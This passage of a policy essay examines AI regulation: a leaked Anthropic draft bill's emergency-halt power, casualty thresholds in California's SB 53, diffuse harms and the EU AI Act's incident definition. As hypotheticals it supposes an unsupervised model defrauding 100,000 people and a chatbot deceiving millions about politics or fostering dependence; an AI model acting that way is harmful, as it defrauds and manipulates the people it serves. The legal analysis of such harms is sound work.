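Cimino compared the proposed power with the way courts deal with urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible. He wants officials to be able to halt a model first and argue about it afterwards. The comparison may not help Anthropic anyway, because American workplace law sets no minimum number of victims. It lets officials seek an emergency order when a danger could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before ordinary enforcement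 could remove it.

There is a respectable argument for a high bar. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker in some key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. Bullock thought limiting the emergency power might make sense for anyone who didn't trust the executive branch, because a president who disliked an AI company could easily abuse it. Anthropic had recently been in conflict with the administration, and it also had an obvious commercial interest in being hard to stop.

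But requiring a high casualty count is a poor protection against abuse, because a dishonest official can exaggerate her estimate. It also restricts honest officials. In the policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) listed better options, including temporary orders that lapse after a set period unless a court upholds them. It also suggested letting an agency act when a developer hadn't completed a proper independent evaluation, which an official can check without predicting any deaths. A mistaken three-week halt usually does far less harm than a mistaken permanent ban, so weighing the harm of an order against the expected losses without it would justify a temporary halt on weaker evidence.

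*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would revise the draft. Cimino had promised new wording on state laws but only further discussion of the thresholds. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described it as an early, private draft, one of several proposals before Congress. The law firm also noted that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Because the proposed power would depend on risk, a judge could in principle have used it without such harm having occurred, but she would have had no past disaster to compare with the one officials predicted.

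The prospects of all these bills changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state AI laws, and she might go ahead without her Republican co-author.

### Harm without an incident

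SB 53 as enacted counts only harm from "a single incident". The July text said "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Suppose a model with no human supervision tricks 100,000 people out of $15,000 each over a year. The total is $1.5 billion, which is above the limit if the whole scheme counts. If each theft is a separate incident, the largest is only $15,000. A prosecutor could argue that the fraud was one long incident, but legislators removed the other words, which would weaken that argument.

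Many disasters have been a series of separate harms rather than a single incident. Doctors prescribed the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and around 10,000 babies were born with severe damage. The cases were spread across dozens of countries and several years, but people still call them a catastrophe.

The legislators may have had a good reason for the restriction, since slow harm is hard to trace to its cause. A chatbot with 500 million users that raised each user's risk of suicide by one in a million per year would cause about 500 deaths a year, ten times California's threshold. But if about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 45,000 of those users would have died by suicide anyway. The chatbot would raise that number by about 1 per cent, which is easily lost in normal yearly variation.

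The counterfactual account of harm is useful here, although it did badly with the two gunmen. Researchers can't tell which 500 people would have lived without the chatbot, but they might be able to show that about 500 would have, by comparing similar groups with and without access to it. Medical regulators use such comparisons to find side effects that no single doctor would notice. So a definition of harm that suits a murder trial may be wrong for monitoring a product with hundreds of millions of users.

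Some harm isn't included in either of California's counts. If a chatbot deceives ten million people about politics, or makes them so dependent on its approval that they stop trusting their own judgment, it may injure nobody and damage no property. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to 5 would not cover such harm. The expert who thought a capability dangerous if it weakens people's control over their own decisions should therefore argue about what the law counts rather than where it sets the threshold.

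The EU's AI Act goes further. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A broader definition doesn't guarantee that regulators will hear about more cases. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the reporting duty for the most advanced models depends on this one definition, and suggests that uncertainty about its scope may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

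California addresses one kind of slow harm in a separate law. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots there have had to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as by referring them to a crisis line. The duty does not depend on how many people have died or on proof that a chatbot has ever caused a death.
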